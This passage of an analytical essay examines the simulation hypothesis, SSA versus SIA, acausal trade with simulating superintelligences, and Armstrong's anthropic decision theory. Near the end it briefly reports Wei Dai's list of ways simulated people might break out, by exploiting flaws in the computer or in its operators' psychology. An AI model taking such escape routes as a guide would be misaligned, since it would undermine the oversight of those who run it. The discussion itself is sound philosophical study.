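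This is a serious problem for SSA but a much smaller one for SIA. Suppose there are 1,000 probes. A probe that sees the event makes a billion copies with a pop-up, and a probe that doesn't makes one copy without a pop-up. Compare the hypothesis that no probe saw the event with the hypothesis that exactly one did. Under SSA, seeing no pop-up favours the first hypothesis by about a million to one. Under SIA, it favours the first by only 1,000 to 999, which is what you should conclude from learning that your own probe didn't see the event. The post's author agreed that the thought experiment doesn't apply directly to SIA, but maintained that SIA also leads to conclusions about things that can't yet have affected anyone's brain.

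A commenter replied that evidence about distant things doesn't always need a signal. If you and a copy of you carry identical sealed letters and open them after losing contact, you learn what is in the other letter by reading yours. The author answered that this doesn't help with independent random events, such as separate quantum experiments in distant places. That seems right, but a simulator's sampling policy is in the logical past of the people it simulates, so their experiences can be evidence about that policy, much as a letter is evidence about its writer. The objection is stronger against using our observations to learn about simulators that aren't simulating us.

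The post also argues against treating our survival as evidence. For example, anyone who considers whether the Cold War was dangerous has survived it, so everyone who updates on their survival updates in the same direction, and we could have predicted that in advance. According to the post, you couldn't have been an ancient Greek or an alien, so you can't be surprised to be yourself.

However, people in 1945 could ask the same question before they knew whether they would survive. Someone might have thought war was equally likely to be rare or common, and given themselves a 90 per cent chance of living through the following decades if it was rare and a 10 per cent chance if it was common. If they survived, they would have good reason to favour the view that war is rare. The people who died couldn't draw the opposite conclusion, but that doesn't make the survivor's reasoning unsound. And if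 a war leaves survivors, as Shlegeris expected, some people do see evidence that war is common.

### Unusual positions

*Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* treats an interest in AI as evidence of being in a simulation. In its thought experiment, a soul wakes up as a random one of the 100 billion or more humans who have lived so far. The chance of becoming one of the first thousand people to try to influence the creation of a superintelligence is at most one in 100 million. If simulators run the thoughts of such people far more often than anyone else's, the same experience is much more likely in a simulation.

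One commenter argued that everyone is special in some way, and asked how likely it is that his name is Alex, given that his name is Alex. Suppose there are a thousand possible distinctions, and each belongs independently to one person in a thousand. About 63 per cent of people then have at least one, so having some distinction is weak evidence for any theory. The post's author replied that the soul, before it woke up, would pick out the people who influence the most important event in history, but wouldn't pick out the name Alex. The reply is fair if the theory specified the distinction in advance, and the trade motive gives simulators a particular interest in people who influence AI. The commenter also noted that nearly everyone who wants to change the world believes they can take part in something of the greatest importance, so the belief is much more common than the influence.

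Being in an unusual position is evidence of being simulated only if the simulator treats people in that position differently. Suppose an unsimulated history contains eight billion people, 10,000 of whom have real influence over AI. If a simulator makes 100 complete copies of it, an influential researcher and a baker each have 100 simulated counterparts. Both should think it 99 per cent likely that they are simulated, and the researcher's work makes no difference to that estimate. Now suppose the simulator also makes a million copies that take less computation, in which only the 10,000 have experiences. The baker's odds of being simulated stay at 100 to 1, while the researcher's rise to 1,000,100 to 1.

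Someone who reads about AI but has no influence over it is in the baker's position. If most simulations contained only influential people, this reader's lack of influence would be evidence that they weren't in one of those simulations.

### The evidence in *Our Reality*

*Our Reality* gives the longest list of supposed evidence for a particular simulator, the paperclip maximiser that maps its future rivals. Most items on it are also likely if nobody is simulating us.

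| Observation | Why the rival-mapper would produce it | Why an unsimulated world might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| We see no aliens | Only a civilisation free of alien control is worth simulating | Civilisations may be rare or seldom spread |
| We are early in the universe's history | Early rivals occupy more space | Civilisations that spread may prevent later ones from arising |
| There is much suffering | The simulator is indifferent to it | Evolution doesn't aim to prevent it |
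| People race to build dangerous AI | Wiser species need fewer runs | Firms and states compete |
| Nobody knows what kind of AI we will build | Uncertain outcomes need more runs | Technology is hard to forecast |
| Most people think they are unsimulated | Accurate runs need people with realistic beliefs | They are right |
| Technology is advancing quickly | The simulator reaches the important period sooner | Each advance helps with the next |

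The last column doesn't show that the likelihoods are equal. But the post's argument requires them to differ substantially, and the post explains the observations without comparing how likely they are under each hypothesis. For the belief that we are unsimulated, the likelihoods should be nearly equal, because the simulator copies the beliefs of people in unsimulated worlds.

The absence of aliens may even count against the theory. According to the post, if intelligent life is rare, or the expansion of the universe keeps civilisations apart, the paperclip maximiser may expect never to meet a rival. If its simulations are accurate, the absence of aliens inside them suggests that civilisations are also rare outside, which weakens its reason to run them. This problem doesn't arise for a superintelligence that trades with partners in other universes.

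Some of the evidence mainly distinguishes one kind of simulation from another. The post notes that many people would think it wrong to create suffering for entertainment or historical interest, and that history lacks a satisfying plot. It adds that its writers don't have the exciting roles they might expect in a video game, though it says this point doesn't apply to Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Suppose the initial probabilities are 90 per cent for no simulation, 5 per cent for the rival-mapper and 5 per cent for a simulator that wants entertainment, and that the amount of suffering we see is certain on the first two hypotheses and 10 per cent likely on the third. Seeing that suffering raises the probability of the rival-mapper only from 5 to 5.2 per cent, and lowers the total probability of simulation from 10 to 5.8 per cent.

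The observations also overlap. Living shortly before the singularity, being interested in it, not knowing what AI we will build and racing to build it may all follow from one fact, that we live when people are developing powerful AI. If each observation favours simulation by three to one, four independent observations would favour it by 81 to one, but four consequences of the same fact may favour it by only three to one.

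The post counts both the complexity of the world and the simplicity of its laws as evidence that we are simulated, since complexity suggests accurate modelling and simple laws save computation, though it acknowledges that the two are in tension. If an observation would raise the probability of a theory, failing to make that observation has to lower it. For example, if a theory has a probability of 10 per cent, and there is an even chance of a result that would raise it to 20 per cent, the opposite result would have to reduce it to zero.

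A commenter on *Our Reality* proposed a more specific test. If the simulator concentrates on histories that small disturbances can change, important events should seem to depend on coincidences more often than unimportant ones. The commenter had joked about this after a bullet missed Donald Trump by half an inch. The prediction does distinguish the hypotheses, but historians and journalists examine important events more closely, so they would find more coincidences behind them even in an unsimulated world. A useful test would compare important and unimportant events that people had studied equally closely.

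Physics provides some evidence against simulation. Another commenter would expect a simulator with a narrow purpose to use laws suited to that purpose, whereas our laws require an enormous amount of computation for things that hardly affect AI. If simulators run exponentially more histories as they reduce the detail, most simulated people should live in worlds with about as little detail as conscious life allows. Physicists have also found nothing like the visible shortcuts in video games. Suppose half of all simulated people with our level of science would have found such shortcuts. Not finding any then halves the odds that we are simulated. The odds change less if the simulator hides its shortcuts well.

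*Our Reality* predicts that glitches exist but that people who influence AI won't notice them. Someone at OpenAI should therefore be less likely to notice or accept a real glitch than someone at a malaria charity. In principle, one could test this by comparing reports from the two groups, but people in either group might misremember or imagine things. We would expect no convincing reports from either group if nobody simulates us.

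*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes simulators that edit minds so that false mathematics seems proven. If someone discovers an inconsistency, the simulators rewind that person's thoughts and remove the discovery. This hypothesis is compatible with almost anything we might see, so what we do see gives it little support. If it were true, we also couldn't rely on our reasoning about our logical past. A trader that wants accurate statistics has good reason not to edit minds like this, because people with false mathematical beliefs might build different machines from the ones it is trying to learn about.

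## How to act if some of our copies are simulated

Tallinn ended his talk by warning people who decide they are probably simulated not to conclude that nothing they do matters much. He gave two reasons to go on behaving as if we lived in an ordinary physical universe.

Tallinn argued that simulated actions still have consequences. Nobody would run a simulation without caring how it turned out, and the people inside determine how it turns out, so they can influence the simulator's world. He also argued that some of our copies are unsimulated, and their actions affect a real universe that nobody is supervising. In a deterministic world, a physical copy in the same state as a simulated one has to do the same thing, so if the simulated copies give up, the unsimulated ones do too. Tallinn borrowed a comparison from Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute behind the conference. A man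 who thinks he is Napoleon, and knows that most people who think so are in mental institutions, should still act like Napoleon, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 copies of one person, and 999 of them are simulated. Suppose also that the unsimulated copy's choice is a million times as important as a simulated copy's, because it can affect the whole future of a civilisation.

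- simulated copies: 999 × 1 = 999
- unsimulated copy: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

Although 99.9 per cent of the copies are simulated, the unsimulated one matters a million times as much as each of them, so it carries about 1,000 times their combined weight. The simulated copies would have equal weight in total only if there were a million of them for each unsimulated one. The ratio is the same for someone who thinks of themselves as a single copy but doesn't know which one they are, because a 0.1 per cent chance of mattering a million times as much is worth about 1,000 times a 99.9 per cent chance of mattering only as much as a simulated copy.

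Some people distrust this reasoning because it resembles Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the reward would be so large if God exists. But Tallinn's advice is about how to act, not what probability to assign, and people take a one-in-a-thousand chance seriously in ordinary life. The resemblance is closer if simulated copies outnumber unsimulated ones by 10^24 to one.

The calculation also assumes that we have unsimulated copies. A simulator could run histories under laws that hold in no real universe, or add miracles to them, and the people in those histories might have no unsimulated counterparts. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that we have any, the unsimulated copies' advantage falls from 1,000 to 100, which is still enough to settle most questions. Many choices don't depend on the comparison. A person deciding whether to help a sick neighbour has the same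 reason to help in a simulation as outside one, provided simulated neighbours can suffer.

### Helping now or helping the far future

The comparison matters when an action's benefits come only in the long run. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that if few simulations last through all of human history, people who may be simulated should care less about humanity's future and live more for today. For example, they may have less reason to save for retirement because the simulation may end before they retire. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Hanson in its essay and tries to work out how large this effect is.

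Its calculation uses five quantities. E is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, and N is the amount that an average civilisation at our stage will go on to compute. F is the share of N that simulates planets about to colonise space. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of ours, since future experience may be more intense and easier to control. D is a discount for how hard it is to influence the far future reliably.

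For each unsimulated planet there are then NF/E simulated ones. An action that helps people now is worth E on every planet, or E + NF in total. An action aimed at the far future is worth NTD, but only on the unsimulated planet, because the simulated ones have no far future. So

value of far-future action / value of action now = NTD / (E + NF)

The essay's guesses are 10,000 for T and one in a thousand for D, and its figure for F is one part in a million. If N is 10^30 times E, actions aimed at the far future are about ten million times as valuable as actions that help now. Without any simulations they would be 10^31 times as valuable, so the simulated copies remove nearly all of the advantage but don't reverse it.

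A larger future can't restore the advantage. A civilisation with more computing power has more at stake, but it can also simulate more copies of planets like ours, so once N is large, the ratio stays close to TD/F. This weakens the example with 1,000 copies, because it treated the number of simulated copies and the importance of the unsimulated one as unrelated. If T were 1 and F were one in a hundred, helping now would be ten times as valuable as helping the far future. The essay describes its figure of ten million as too uncertain to settle the question.

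### What a trader learns from our conduct

If the simulator is a trader, we can say more about Tallinn's first reason, because the trader would use our conduct to estimate what civilisations like ours produce. Under a compromise like Oesterheld's, a value system's weight depends partly on how many superintelligences hold it. So if people in our position build machines that share their values and reciprocate, the trader may do more for those values in its own universe.

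The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay argues that one simulation run probably makes little difference, and compares it to one person's answer in a survey of 5,000. One run out of 5,000 can change an estimated share by at most 0.02 percentage points, and one out of a million by at most 0.0001 points.

However, a small change in the estimate can occasionally change a large decision. Imagine a trader that controls a million stars and will use them to do favours for civilisations like ours only if more than half of their superintelligences reciprocate. It simulates a million histories, and the share that reciprocate is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. The chance that our run tips the result is about one in 600,000, and the use of a million stars depends on that result, so on average our run decides what happens to about 1.7 stars. That is a lot for one planet to influence,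 but much less than an unsimulated civilisation could control if it spread through its galaxy.

An individual has little effect on how a run turns out, but may be making the same decision in many runs. If one run in a thousand contains people who will decide as we do, and the decision makes a reciprocating superintelligence 1 percentage point more likely in those runs, the trader's estimate rises by one part in 100,000. This is true whether the trader runs a million histories or a trillion, because in a larger sample each run counts for less but proportionally more runs contain the decision.

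A trader wants to know what a civilisation actually builds, and unsimulated people also wonder whether they are simulated. If that thought makes people generous, it makes the unsimulated ones generous too, so the trader's estimate is correct even if they are generous only to impress the trader. Being a good partner is therefore the best way to look like one in such a sample, and both of Tallinn's reasons recommend roughly the same behaviour.

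The essay raises two further doubts. We may not want to help our simulators, because their values could be opposed to ours. And if we help them merely by showing how civilisations develop, that gives us no reason to do one thing rather than another. The first doubt is more serious if the simulator is preparing for rivals, because our conduct then helps it prepare for civilisations like ours. The second is weaker if the simulator is a trader, because what we build then affects what it does for our values.

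### Nuclear war as a question of policy

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's post that nuclear war might be common even though we have avoided it, because simulators may stop simulating histories that it ruins. He worked out what this meant for policy in a dialogue with himself.

Kokotajlo imagined two worlds, World Safe, where nuclear war is rare, and World Dangerous, where it is common. In both worlds most people in our era are simulated, and nobody simulates the aftermath of a war. He asked which policy would best hedge between the two worlds, rather than which world we are probably in. What simulated people do matters little, so the policy should suit unsimulated people, and most unsimulated people with evidence like ours live in World Safe. The argument therefore supports treating nuclear weapons as not dangerous. The comment originally concluded the opposite,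 but Kokotajlo later corrected this as a typing error, saying he had meant "NOT dangerous/likely". He agreed with the corrected conclusion only tentatively.

We can check this with the earlier figures. Of 1,000 unsimulated civilisations, 900 avoid war if war is rare and 100 avoid it if war is common, and the simulator collects a fixed quota of surviving runs. With a quota of a million, SIA makes the two worlds almost equally likely. But if an unsimulated civilisation's choice matters a million times more than a simulated one's, the weights are 901 million for World Safe and 101 million for World Dangerous. Someone choosing a policy should therefore act as if the odds were 8.9 to one in favour of war being rare, compared with nine to one if they had never heard of simulations.

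"Not dangerous" is still too strong, because even in this version of World Safe, one in ten unsimulated civilisations has a nuclear war. A risk that large would justify expensive precautions. Kokotajlo's reasoning shows only that the possibility of being simulated is a poor reason to take more precautions than we otherwise would.

Lukas Finnveden replied that the argument does make nuclear war relatively more likely if we are simulated. But such simulations are probably short, so preventing a war inside one has only short-term benefits. He thought that if we are likely enough to be unsimulated for long-term concerns to dominate, we should plan as if we are unsimulated, and the effect of simulators on the historical record no longer matters. This reply is less useful to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. In Kokotajlo's two worlds, most of those people are simulated, and a war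 would hurt them too unless the simulator ended the run first.

### Wei Dai's change of mind

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, argued in 2010 that we shouldn't assign a probability to being a particular copy. He suggested that we instead identify with all of our copies and choose for all of them at once. Someone who did this might still find that the unsimulated copy's decisions had the most important consequences, and act mostly as if that copy were the only one.

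Part of his reason was that our decisions can affect how many copies we have. He compared this to a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who can't remember whether he has already passed the first exit. He reaches the second exit only if he drives past the first, so he can't work out how likely he is to be at the second until he knows what he will do. The simulator in *Our Reality* raises the same difficulty. It runs fewer histories of wise species, so if people like us choose more wisely, fewer of us are simulated.

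About fifteen years later, Dai wrote that influencing the multiverse through his simulated copies had become about as important to him as influencing unsimulated universes. He gave four reasons:

1. There are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, and so more simulations containing him than he had thought.
2. Simulators may have many motives besides interest in their ancestors, including acausal trade, research on the distribution of superintelligences, collecting philosophical ideas, entertainment and altruism.
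3. He has been fortunate in ways that seem more likely if he is simulated.
4. Humanity seems more likely than it did in 2010 to develop advanced AI without its key decision-makers considering important philosophical and strategic ideas, which makes it less valuable to try to influence unsimulated universes.

The first two reasons increase the number of simulated copies in the weighting example, while the fourth reduces the importance of the unsimulated one. If there were a hundred times as many simulated copies and the unsimulated copy's choice mattered a tenth as much, the two sides would be about equal. So Dai's position doesn't require assumptions very different from Tallinn's. Dai's third reason is the weakest, because good fortune is evidence of being simulated only if simulators are more likely to simulate fortunate people. When a reader asked how anyone could reason about universes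 with so much computing power, Dai agreed it was very difficult and said his view was only a best guess.

It has little practical effect on him. He treats possible simulators as an extra audience when he thinks and writes, and hopes his ideas will interest or benefit some simulators even if people here ignore them.

Dai has also listed more dramatic ways simulated people might affect a richer universe. They could exploit a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators could let them out through altruism, acausal trade or a wish for someone to talk to. One commenter in the forum debate thinks that even a small chance of breaking out is worth more than anything we could do in an unsimulated universe, where we may well go extinct. Breaking out seems unlikely to work against a simulator that stops each run before the people inside have a superintelligence to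 help them.

A commenter on *Our Reality* rejects the approach of finding out where most of our copies are. On this view, "reality" means whatever should matter to our decisions, and even an exact simulation may not matter. If someone we will never meet thought about our behaviour, or wrote down a huge number that encodes a mind exactly like ours, we would have no reason to act differently. The commenter therefore cares about the physical world, however many copies exist elsewhere, but allows that superintelligent reflection might reveal other things to care about.

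This is a consistent position, and a good reply to anyone who thinks the number of copies alone determines what we should do. The comparison with a written number is less convincing. A number on a page has no experiences, whereas the argument that we are simulated depends on simulated people having them. Anyone who cares about suffering has some reason to care about the suffering of simulated people. Another participant in the debate replied that if we are simulated, the simulation and its owners are the physical world that matters to us, and that we may have no other physical world if the simulator is studying merely possible histories.

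### Armstrong's linked decisions

Dai and this commenter disagree about what to care about, and neither needs a probability of being simulated to state their view. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns this into a general method. Armstrong doesn't choose between SIA and SSA, because neither determines what a person should do. Someone who uses SSA with evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what others will choose, generally makes the same decisions as someone who uses SIA with causal decision theory.

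*Duplication versus probability* explains why being copied differs from taking a chance. Suppose someone at the bottom of a hole can either use a wire rope that works half the time or pull a lever that leaves one copy of them at the bottom and puts another at the top. The lever always gets a copy out, so a person who wants somebody to reach the top should prefer it, even though it can seem to give them a 50 per cent chance of escape.

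Armstrong applies the same idea to Sleeping Beauty, whom the researchers wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, they offer her a coupon that pays £1 on tails. What is the most she should pay? If both copies would buy it at a price of x pounds, and she cares about their total winnings, the coupon is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive when x is below 2/3. If she cares about the average winnings of her copies, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive only when x is below 1/2. The calculation uses the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2 in both cases. A Beauty who cares about the total bets like someone who uses SIA, and one who cares about the average bets like someone who uses SSA.

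| What Beauty cares about | Most she should pay |
|---|---|
| A cause, such as making paperclips | 67p |
| Total welfare of her copies | 67p |
| Average welfare of her copies | 50p |
| Herself, defined by physical continuity | 67p |
| Herself, defined by psychological continuity | 50p |

SSA's problem with reference classes also reappears, because her decision depends on whose average welfare she values. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies and ten other people, the most she will pay rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number of other people grows.

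Suppose two worlds are equally likely before anyone counts observers. One contains a single unsimulated copy of you, and the other contains an unsimulated copy and 999 simulated ones. If you care about the total winnings of your copies, you should pay up to 99.9p for a coupon that pays £1 if the simulator exists. But suppose you are choosing between two projects for the far future, one that works only if the simulator exists and one that works only if it doesn't. Only unsimulated copies have a far future, and each world contains one of them, so you should treat the projects as equally promising, even though you should bet heavily that the simulator exists.

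Armstrong uses the same reasoning to remove a well-known objection to SIA. Suppose physics allows two possible universes, and the larger contains a trillion trillion times as many people like a certain "presumptuous philosopher". He therefore offers to bet at a trillion trillion to one that the larger universe is the real one. Armstrong says that if the philosopher is selfish, he should bet at even odds, because he collects only his own winnings. If he wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, the extreme odds are reasonable, because a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet if the universe is large. Finnveden drew a similar conclusion about nuclear war. He thinks people who choose a policy for all their copies and want the most good in total needn't worry about which observers survive, because they make the same decisions as someone using SIA with causal decision theory.

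In the coupon example the copies are identical, so they are certain to choose alike. For agents who differ, Armstrong defines a "linking" as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who believe they will choose alike expect 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so both cooperate and confirm the belief. If they believe they will choose differently, each expects 0 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so both defect and the belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility using ordinary probabilities.

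Advice to choose for all your copies doesn't tell you what to do until you decide how much each copy's experience matters. A question that someone put to Dai shows this. One machine will reveal tomorrow whether you are simulated, and you can connect it to a second machine that then gives you pleasure if you are and pain if you aren't. Should you switch the second machine on? If 999 simulated copies would each get one unit of pleasure and the unsimulated copy would get 100 units of pain, someone who adds up the welfare of all the copies should switch it on. The unsimulated copy's greater influence on the future is irrelevant here, because the choice affects only these experiences. A selfish person first has to decide which copies count as themselves, and Armstrong suspects that selfishness has no stable definition in such cases.

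Anthropic decision theory can handle infinitely many observers, for instance if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. But it is incomplete for agents who differ, because they may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and Armstrong assumes they have an agreed method. He also leaves aside cases where agents' decisions are probably but not certainly linked. A trader that simplifies its simulated people would create many who usually decide as we do but sometimes don't, and the theory doesn't yet have a rule for how much weight our decisions should give them.
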